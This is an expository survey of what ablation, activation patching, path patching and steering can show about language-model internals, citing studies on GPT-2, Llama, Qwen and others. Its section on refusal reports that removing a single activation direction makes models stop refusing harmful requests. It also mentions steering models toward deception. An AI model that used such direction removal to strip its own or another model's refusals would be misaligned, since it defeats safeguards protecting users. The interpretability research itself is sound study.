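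Their method starts from a set S that the researcher already believes to be important. It gives every other component u a score:

score of u = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

A bystander has little effect whether or not the name movers are ablated, so its score is near zero. A component with the same effect in both cases also scores zero. A backup scores high because its effect grows when the name movers are ablated. GPT-2 Small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so the method takes 282 ablations and two reference runs per prompt, far fewer runs than testing every pair of heads would take.

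For a randomly chosen backup and a randomly chosen other head, the score ranked the backup higher about 94% of the time. The best attribution method that used only the intact network did so about 67% of the time. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, the score's 94% fell to 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. Removing the name movers and also holding the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

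Gong and colleagues prove that single ablation cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The two can have the same activation, the same influence on the output for small changes, and the same single-ablation effect in the intact network, so no score based only on those quantities can separate them.

The method still depends on choosing the right S, and it can miss a pair of backups if either could replace S alone. The evidence outside this circuit is modest. Across twelve further cases, the rank correlation between the score and a separate measure of repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.123.

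### The dose axis

Gong and colleagues picture the part that compensates for an ablation as inactive until the ablation happens. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating parts were responding to the signal all along, and that researchers misread this because they delete the signal instead of varying it.

In one experiment, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classified factual statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the attribute they asserted, with one true and the other false. In every model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict.

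Let a be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and a′ its activation on the partner. If a researcher replaces a with a value v, the dose λ is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

At a dose of +1 the neuron keeps its own activation, and at −1 it has its partner's. At 0 it sits at the midpoint, which favours neither verdict. Suppose that a is 4 and a′ is −2. Then m is 1 and Δ is −6:

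| Replacement | v | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +1 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 2 | 2 | +1/3 |
| Midpoint | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1/3 |
| The partner's activation | −2 | −1 |

Zero ablation pushes the neuron past neutral here, towards the wrong verdict. Mean ablation leaves a third of the original signal in place. The dose also varies from pair to pair. Because Δ is in the denominator, a pair with a small contrast can receive a very large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues saw mean ablation reach a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of statements gives either +1, which changes nothing, or −1, which reverses the signal, with roughly equal probability.

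Next, they measured how a later direction r responds. (Their directions were neurons and similar units that they read off the weights.) They held the core at a dose, replaced r's activation with its value on the partner prompt under the mirrored dose, and recorded how much of the verdict's margin disappeared. This is r's contribution, E, and it followed what they call an affine law:

E(λ) = own + γλ

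Here "own" is r's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is how strongly r responds to the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

Suppose a counterweight's own contribution is 0.5 and its slope is −1.5. In the intact network its contribution is −1, so it opposes the verdict. With the doses from the table, mean ablation raises its contribution to 0 and zero ablation raises it to +1. A researcher using mean ablation would therefore report a compensation of 1, and one using zero ablation would report 2, although the slope is the same in both cases.

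Of the 81 later directions that the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½, where the median error was 9% of the direction's range. Slopes also tended to be steeper where the core's output more closely matched r's input weights, which suggests that the slopes reflect how the network is wired. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

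These straight lines are evidence against a switch, because a part that became active only when the signal was lost would produce a line that stayed flat and then rose. Gong and colleagues' own figures are also consistent with a gradual response, since the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before any ablation. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities, and in doing so reaches the related result that apparent self-repair can arise without any repair mechanism.

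But the main experiments behind the law cover only one task and read the verdict at one token, and nobody knows whether the law extends to free text. It holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and the response levels off past −1. Ahmad and colleagues picked directions whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about networks in general. They also acknowledge that a component might barely respond in the intact network and switch on only after an ablation.

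### The strongest claim on each axis

When an ablation does lower performance, these are the strongest statements that it supports:

| Axis | Strongest statement |
|---|---|
| Unit | The behaviour depends on this component or, after a joint ablation, on something in this set |
| Role | The network uses something in the component's output that varies with the input |
| Range of inputs | This holds on average for the kind of inputs tested |
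| Size of effect | With this replacement, and after any self-repair, performance falls by this much |

Confirming a claim about a component's role requires optimal ablation, or a good approximation to it. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that hurts performance least. If performance still drops, the network must be using the way the output varies across inputs. A drop after replacing the output with zeros or an average could come from an unsuitable constant.

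Ablating a component doesn't identify what it does, or even show that its role is specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and MLPs hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size. But ablating the circuit for a different task hurt almost as much, with an average gap of 0.7 points under one method of finding circuits and 5.4 under another. These ablations replaced activations with zeros, and replacing them with means led to the same conclusions. An ablation could therefore support the claim that a set of heads and MLPs is important for addition, but not that the set is specific to addition.

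Optimal ablation also supports the strongest claim about the size of a component's effect. Any other replacement that ignores the input reduces performance at least as much on average, so a researcher can say that average performance drops by at least the measured amount when the component's output stops depending on the input. A researcher who uses zeros or means has to name the replacement when reporting the result, because a different replacement could produce a much smaller drop.

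## What can activation patching confirm?

An ablation can show that a network uses something in a component's output, but not what. Activation patching can narrow this down, because the researcher chooses the prompt that the replacement activation comes from, and so chooses what differs between the two runs.

### Restoring and corrupting

Most patching experiments use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, usually called denoising, tests whether that activation restores the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, usually called noising, tests whether it breaks the behaviour.

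Heimersheim and Nanda use two tiny circuits to show that the directions can disagree. In both, a component C reads from components A and B:

| Circuit | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, since B is still corrupted | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one of them | Behaviour returns | No effect, since B is still clean |

A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence. If restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the activation may still hold one of two things that the network needs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, goes too far in saying that such a result means the relevant information was somewhere else.

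A successful restoration shows that information has reached a component, but not where the network computed it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The circuit needs both, but restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back because the neuron's clean activation already reflects what the head did. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise describes activation patching as a way to find where a signal takes effect, including places that only route or collect it.

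### The choice of prompts

If a component's activity is the same on both prompts, patching it does nothing. The pair of prompts therefore determines which properties an experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", including these:

| Names in the corrupted prompt, in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
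|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and whether it came first or second |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the answer (it comes second in both prompts) |
| John, Mary, Alice | Unclear | Whether any name occurs twice |

A component that signals to later layers that a name comes next would behave the same way on all of these prompts, so none of the patches could detect it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions. One kind of corrupted prompt changes the symbol of the correct option and another changes its content, so a patch can transfer information about one without the other.

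For the same reason, Wang and colleagues had to vary the repeated name and its position separately to learn which mattered more in the S-inhibition heads' output.

### Testing a connection

Patching a component affects everything downstream of it. To test whether one component uses another's output, a researcher has to change only what passes between them. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, does this.

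Take a network with two layers, f and g, each of which adds its result to the residual stream:

output = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

The term f(x) occurs twice because the first layer's result reaches the output both directly and through the second layer. Ordinary patching with another input x′ changes both occurrences:

x + f(x′) + g(x + f(x′))

Path patching can change only the one inside g:

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x′))

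If this gives the same output as the normal run, the second layer makes no use of the difference between f(x) and f(x′).

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended activation patching to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter, and the test runs all the other paths on a different input. They tried it on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the simplest account, an induction head gets both what to look for and what to copy directly from the tokens. The only other information it needs is which token came before each token, and an earlier head supplies that.

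The researchers scored accounts on a scale where 0% means doing no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means matching the full model's loss on every token. The simplest account scored 28.2%. When they also let information about the same tokens pass through other first-layer heads, the score rose to 48.6%. The induction heads therefore also use information about a token that other first-layer heads pass on, which the simplest account left out. Patching a whole first-layer head would be too coarse to test such accounts, because it changes what that head sends to every later component.

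Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. But what counts as "direct" depends on the procedure. Wang and colleagues froze the other attention heads and let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" path between two of their heads could still run through an MLP.

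### Contrast and level

It's tempting to treat patching and ablation as two ways to measure one thing, a component's importance. Khemais proved that they measure different things, even in a very simple network. In his model, several carriers (heads or MLPs, for example) each add a contribution to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. For a single carrier:

change from patching = its contribution on the other input − its contribution on this input

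change from ablating = −(its contribution on this input)

The effect of patching a carrier depends on how much its contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on the size of its contribution on one input. Neither effect limits the size of the other. For example, a carrier that contributes 10 on both inputs has a large effect when ablated and none when patched.

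Suppose the score is −2 plus the contributions of two carriers, and each carrier contributes 2.5 on input A and 0.5 on input B. A positive score gives one answer and a negative score the other.

| Intervention | Score | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| None, on A | −2 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 3 | – |
| None, on B | −2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1 | – |
| Copy one carrier from A into B | −2 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Yes |
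| Copy one carrier from B into A | −2 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 1 | No |
| Ablate one carrier on A | −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 | No |
| Ablate one carrier on B | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 | No |

A researcher who only copies activations from A into B will report that either carrier can decide the answer. One who only ablates will report that the network can do without either carrier. Both reports are correct, and self-repair can't explain the difference because this network has none. Neither result shows whether a particular carrier is responsible for the answer.

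Khemais also found this pattern in a small transformer he trained to look up values by key, with queries in two formats. Copying the first MLP's output from a query in one format to a query in the other changed the answer 85% of the time, and the median patch moved the score by 1.043 times the gap between the two inputs. But when he ablated the same site by editing the weights, the model still answered 57% of the queries in the receiving format correctly.

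### The interaction term

In the example with two carriers, a patch moves the score by 2 in either direction, because the contributions simply add up. Real transformers are less tidy. Later layers combine a component's output with everything else in the stream, so the effect of a patch can depend on whether the rest of the run is clean or corrupted. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence. With h for the component's activity and m for the measure:

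restoring effect = m(corrupted run with clean h) − m(corrupted run)

corrupting effect = m(clean run) − m(clean run with corrupted h)

interaction = corrupting effect − restoring effect

If we score a working behaviour as 1 and a broken one as 0, component A has an interaction of +1 in the circuit where C needs both inputs and −1 in the circuit where C needs only one.

They applied this to GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John, using 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. Restoring one of the name mover heads raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked the head 12th, because the interaction of −2.281 offset most of its effect.

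The nine heads that detect the repeated name (duplicate token, previous token and induction heads) showed the opposite pattern. Corrupting them did enough damage to place all nine among the top 26 heads. Restoring them did almost nothing and placed only one in the top 26, because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for them to detect. A ranking of heads by "importance" therefore depends on the direction of the patch.

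How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts. The rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ in a single word, singular in one and plural in the other. With the sentences about Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the latter figure fell to 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound that explains the trend:

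|interaction| ≤ (change in the component's output) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (curvature of the later layers' response)

Similar prompts make the first two factors small, and the interaction is zero if the later layers simply add the two changes. But very similar prompts can also keep the experiment from detecting some heads. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, both prompts contain a repeated name, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26.

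The bound is also a reason for caution about benchmarks. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from programs, where they know the right answer. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs tested, so a method can do well on those 99 without having to deal with the interaction.

When researchers patch several components at once, the components interact. Corrupting the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44, towards the right name, while the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, once the circuit was corrupted. A faithfulness test measures these heads only with the circuit intact, so it can't show this reversal.

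### Can a head's activity carry an operation to another prompt?

The claim that a head "selects addition" is stronger than the claim that it matters in addition problems. If the head's activity carries the choice of operation, it should have the same effect in another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

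Quirke first collected the kinds of evidence that researchers usually give for a head's role:

- **Necessity.** Ablating a few heads damages one kind of task more than the others.
- **Decodability.** A simple classifier can read the task from the heads' activity. With sets of five heads, it identified the kind of task with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93.
- **Repair.** After the ablation, putting a head's original activity back at the positions of the prompt undoes most of the damage.

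The last step was to move a head's activity from a source prompt into a target prompt that required a different operation. If the head carries the operation, the model's answer to the target prompt should shift towards the answer that the source prompt's operation would give.

Clock-time tasks in Qwen looked like a promising case. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less probable. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activity at the prompt's positions undid 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's positions. When Quirke then copied this head's activity from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them, the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209.

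Without a control, that result would look like a success, but the patch had transferred the general context of the source prompt and nothing specific to addition. When the source and target prompts used the same operation, the source's answer still rose by 1.338. Answers that made no sense for either operation rose too.

None of the eight cases that passed the repair test at the prompt's positions passed the transfer test:

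| Model and task | Component | Share of damage repaired | Result of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Leading head | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | Third head | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Second head | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | Third head | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Leading head | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Top five heads | 0.98 | −0.006 |
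| Mistral, comparison | Leading head | 0.95 | Controls moved about as much |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five heads | 0.83 | Controls moved about as much |

The results show that necessity, decodability and repair together don't imply that a head carries an operation that works in other prompts. Some part of these models might still carry one, because Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and only on attention heads. Moving a head's activity into a new prompt is also a form of restoring, so the test would miss a head that holds only one of several things the network needs for the operation.

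It is also uncertain whether the test would have detected a portable operation. When a prompt left the task open, adding a known task vector to Qwen's activity raised its success from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, adding a vector switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. Such interventions can therefore work, but neither check involved attention heads in a full-sized model whose prompt already specified another operation.

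Even so, the controls are worth copying, because they take little work and changed the conclusion in the most promising case. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching in unrelated states as a control and testing on new families of prompts.

### Carrying content or keeping the network running

A component might matter because it passes on information specific to the prompt, or because later layers can't function properly without it. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, try to separate these by intervening on the same component twice. They replace its output with its output on another prompt, then with zeros, and compare the squared changes in the logit difference Y:

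swap = E[(Y − Y after swapping)²] / (2 × variance of Y)

zero = E[(Y − Y after zeroing)²] / (2 × variance of Y)

A component is said to transport content if swapping its activation does more harm than zeroing it, and is called a deletion-sensitive substrate if zeroing does more harm.

This is Khemais's distinction between contrast and level, averaged over many prompts. Suppose a component's contribution to Y has mean μ and variance σ², and contributions simply add up. Swapping in the contribution from an independent prompt changes Y by an average squared amount of 2σ², while zeroing the contribution changes it by σ² + μ². Swapping therefore changes Y more exactly when σ² is greater than μ². A contribution that is either 9 or 11 counts as substrate, because swapping gives 2 and zeroing gives 101. One that is either −1 or 1 counts as content, because swapping gives 2 and zeroing gives 1. Both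 carry the same amount of information about the prompt, so a component classed as substrate can still carry such information.

Comparing swapping with zeroing still reveals effects that ordinary scores miss. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on factual prompts, changing activity only at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. Three standard measures of importance ranked the first MLP 9th, 11th and 13th among the model's 24 attention and MLP layers. It ranked first when layers were ordered by how much more harm swapping did than zeroing, with swapping doing 2.31 times as much. For "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing this MLP's output with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from the most likely next word to the 95th.

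To find out what kind of content the component carries, the researchers varied the source of the replacement activation. Each fact has a subject, such as a person, and a relation, such as "is a citizen of".

| Replacement comes from a prompt with | Swap score, first MLP | Swap score, tenth attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| A different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| The same relation | 0.081 | Little change |
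| The same subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |

The first MLP mostly carries information about the relation, and the attention layer mostly carries information about the subject. An ablation could not have supported this claim about their roles, because the claim depends on choosing what the two prompts have in common.

The claim is also specific to one task. On the sentences about Mary and John, zeroing the first MLP did more harm than swapping it, and the strongest content carriers were two late attention layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading component for facts was the first attention layer instead of the first MLP. Guo and colleagues therefore treat a component's role as depending on the task, the replacement prompts and the measure, rather than as a permanent label.

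### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have also used patching to decide where to change a model. In causal tracing, they add noise to the subject of a factual prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", then restore the original activations in a few layers and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The editing method ROME installs a new fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, which its developers chose using tracing. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there.

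Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The team also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

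"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concluded that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing can find where information about a fact is present during a run, whereas editing needs a place from which new information can override the old. Many places meet that need, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. A successful edit therefore can't confirm where a fact is stored.

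Later results are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing effects with editing success across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits worked better at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. Both papers compare parts of a network, while the −0.13 correlation is across facts at a single layer, so their results don't contradict it. Tracing may help identify a good region for edits in some models without predicting which facts will be easy to edit there.

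Even the region can be hard to locate precisely. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three sentences the researchers used. The results tended to fall in a similar part of the network, so they support a claim about a range of layers but not about a single layer.

### The strongest claim on each axis

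When a patch changes the output, these are the strongest statements that it supports:

| Axis | Strongest statement |
|---|---|
| Unit | This component (or, with path patching, this connection) carries a difference between the two prompts that affects the output |
| Role | What it carries depends on the property in which the prompts differ |
| Range of inputs | This holds on average for pairs of prompts built in the same way |
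| Size of effect | Copying in this direction, between these prompts, moves the output by this much |

A claim about a component's role can be only as specific as the difference between the prompts. If they differ in both a name and its position, the patch can't show which one the component carries. If they differ in one property, and patches that leave this property unchanged have little effect, a researcher can say that the component carries that property. The researcher needs a transfer test with controls like Quirke's to say that the component carries an operation that also works in other prompts.

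Measuring the size of an effect by patching in both directions takes four runs per pair. The researcher can report one number if the two effects agree, but has to report both if they differ, as they did for the name mover that scored 2.575 in one direction and 0.294 in the other.

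## What can steering confirm?

In steering, the researcher builds a vector and decides how strongly to add it, whereas the replacement activity in activation patching comes from the network itself. This makes steering convenient for controlling a model, but its results are harder to interpret than those of patching.

To build the vector, researchers usually write two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as formality, and subtract the average activations:

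v = average of h on formal prompts − average of h on informal prompts

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) follows a recipe in which a language model writes five contrasting pairs of prompts for a concept. Combining each pair with 100 questions gives 500 differences in activations to average at each layer. Some researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, and others average them over the answer.

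Anything else that differs between the two sets also ends up in v. For example, in one pair of prompts for formality, the first asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the second asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The prompts differ in formality, but also in whether they ask for an email or a text message.

Suppose that adding v makes the model write more formally. This shows only how the later layers respond once v is added. To claim that the model represents formality along v, we would also need evidence that very different vectors would not work as well, and that the model uses v when nobody is steering it.

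### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's effect on the output can't single it out. Let J be the matrix that describes how each logit responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activations. For a small strength α,

logits after steering ≈ logits before + αJv

Now take a vector v₀ that the later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

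J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

To a first approximation, v has the same effect as v + v₀, v + 2v₀, v + 3v₀ and infinitely many other vectors.

For a small example, take three activation coordinates and two logits, and let the rows of J be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1):

| Vector added | Change in logit 1 | Change in logit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| v = (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| v₀ = (−2, −2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| v + v₀ = (0, −2, 2) | 2 | 0 |

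The vectors (2, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 2) are at right angles, yet they have exactly the same effect on the output. Someone who found either one by steering might call it "the" direction for whatever logit 1 represents.

The algebra is correct, but how far it applies to real models is less clear. J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ has to be a vector that the later layers ignore on all of them. A language model also has many more logits than activation coordinates, so there may be no such vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that there are many such vectors, because the activations they collected from 200 prompts varied along only about 60 dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But these counts don't show which changes the later layers ignore. And with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath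 acknowledge that they did not check the ignored directions directly.

A weaker version of the argument holds even when Jv₀ isn't exactly zero. If v₀ changes the output by less than the test's tolerance, the test can't distinguish v from v + v₀, so both belong to the same equivalence class. Other evidence might still separate them. For example, a researcher might find that activations on ordinary prompts vary along v but hardly at all along v₀.

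### Do the experiments show it?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits on the two models: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered with v, then with v plus a random vector at right angles to it, and scored the resulting texts for the trait. The difference between the two sets of scores, in standard deviations, averaged 0.119 for one model and 0.131 for the other. Two samples of 100 from the same population would differ by about 0.11 on average through chance alone, so the texts were about as similar as they could be. An earlier abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that the altered vectors kept 95–100% of the original's efficacy. Venkatesh and Kurapath also treat pairs of vectors with cosines from −0.54 to +0.32 as equivalent. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and a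 negative value means partly opposite directions.)

These results support the argument only if the random additions were large enough to change v substantially. In the main test, they had a length of 1, while v was a raw difference of averages whose length the paper does not report. If v had a length of 20, adding a unit vector at right angles would turn it by less than 3 degrees. Two vectors that close would produce similar text whether or not the network ignores the added vector.

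An appendix does use random additions as long as v. If the network ignored most of each addition, the logits should hardly have moved. Instead, they moved between 54% and 105% as far as they did when v itself was added to the unsteered model. The authors emphasise that adding a random vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector. That is what one would expect anyway, because the replacement also takes v away. For formality in Qwen, v moved the logits by 43.7 and the random addition moved them by 40.9. If those two changes are roughly at right angles, replacing v should move the logits by about

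√(43.7² + 40.9²) ≈ 60

and the reported figure is 57.8.

The comparison also depends on how much steering changed the scores, because two vectors that do almost nothing will look equivalent however different they are. The paper says that steering reliably shifted behaviour in the intended direction, but shows the size of the shift only in a chart. A better summary would divide the difference in scores between the two steered texts by the difference between steered and unsteered text.

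In another test on several kinds of prompts, the difference between v and its altered version reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisier scoring of those traits. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should make the difference smaller.

The experiments therefore add little to the algebra, although there is other evidence that different vectors can work equally well. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well on average.

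However, a steering direction can be unique. Under a theorem used in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), all directions that raise a concept's probability are parallel if the model has learned to match certain odds between the concept and its opposite. Successful steering alone doesn't show that the model meets this condition, so a researcher who relies on the theorem needs separate evidence.

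### When steering fails

Tan and colleagues found that some behaviours can't be steered at all. Braun followed up by testing 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even when a vector works on average, it may do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along v. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

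The kind of behaviour also matters. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100:

| Target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
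| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The results suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency but can't easily supply the knowledge an impersonation needs. As steering strength increased, the target behaviour typically became more marked and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A high score for a trait may therefore come from text that no longer answers the question.

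Bas and Novak found no relation between the separation of the two sets of examples and the success of steering (a correlation of −0.045), which seems to contradict Braun. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, agree with Braun. They found that simple measures of separation correlated strongly with steerability, even after they controlled for the layer and the dataset. The disagreement may come from how separation was measured. Bas and Novak used the raw difference between averages, whereas Braun's discriminability index also accounts for the spread within each set, so a gap of 5 counts as larger when each set varies by 1 than when each varies by 20.

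Bhattarai and Alhanai also ran a synthetic experiment in which they knew the true direction of a feature. Vectors with better separation tended to be closer to that direction. This is some of the best evidence that a steering vector can approximate a direction the model uses, although in a real model nobody knows the true direction, or whether there is only one.

A failure to steer doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Joshi and colleagues point out that a simple classifier may read a concept accurately from the activations even though steering along the classifier's direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength, or the later layers may not use that direction.

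### Is refusal a single direction?

In the best-known example, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. Removing the direction made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Together, these results are stronger evidence than the effect of adding the direction alone, because the removal shows that the models were relying on something along that direction.

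Later work upheld the finding that a single direction can control refusal, but showed that there is more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. Every direction inside such a cone strengthens refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons. Some are harmful, some are too vague to answer, and some require abilities the model lacks. Each set yielded one direction. These directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed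 mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

If the only measurement had been whether the model refused, all 11 directions would have looked equivalent. Refusal style and ablation both distinguished them. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still declined roughly 30–50% of requests in the groups that were vague or beyond its abilities.

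These results don't rule out an important shared direction. Suppose each of the 11 vectors were an equal mixture of a common direction and one of its own, with the common direction and the 11 individual ones all at right angles to each other. Every pair of vectors would then have a cosine of 0.5, and each vector could induce refusal through the common direction. Joad and colleagues found that removing a direction estimated from all 11 groups together suppressed refusal broadly, which fits this picture. The pairs of vectors close to right angles fit it less well.

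The measured effect of a direction also depends on the prompts used to find it. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, measured refusal by how much the model favours openings such as "I'm sorry" over openings such as "Sure". Removing their direction at one layer of Qwen2.5-Omni lowered this margin by 7.10. When they estimated the direction again with more natural harmless prompts, the drop was only 1.79. The original harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so the original direction may partly have captured phrasing. Similar shifts in the margin often changed one model's answers but never changed another's. Foo and Lee therefore claim to have found where the margin depends on the direction, not where the model computes refusal.

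### Attribution graphs

The claims so far concern one direction at a time. Researchers use an attribution graph to make claims about hundreds of features and the connections between them, and they check those claims with a form of steering. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to all the later ones. For a given prompt, they then build a replacement model in which these features replace the MLPs. They hold the attention weights fixed and add an error term wherever the features fail to match the original.

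The nodes of the graph are mainly the features that are active on the prompt. For a source feature s and a target feature t,

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

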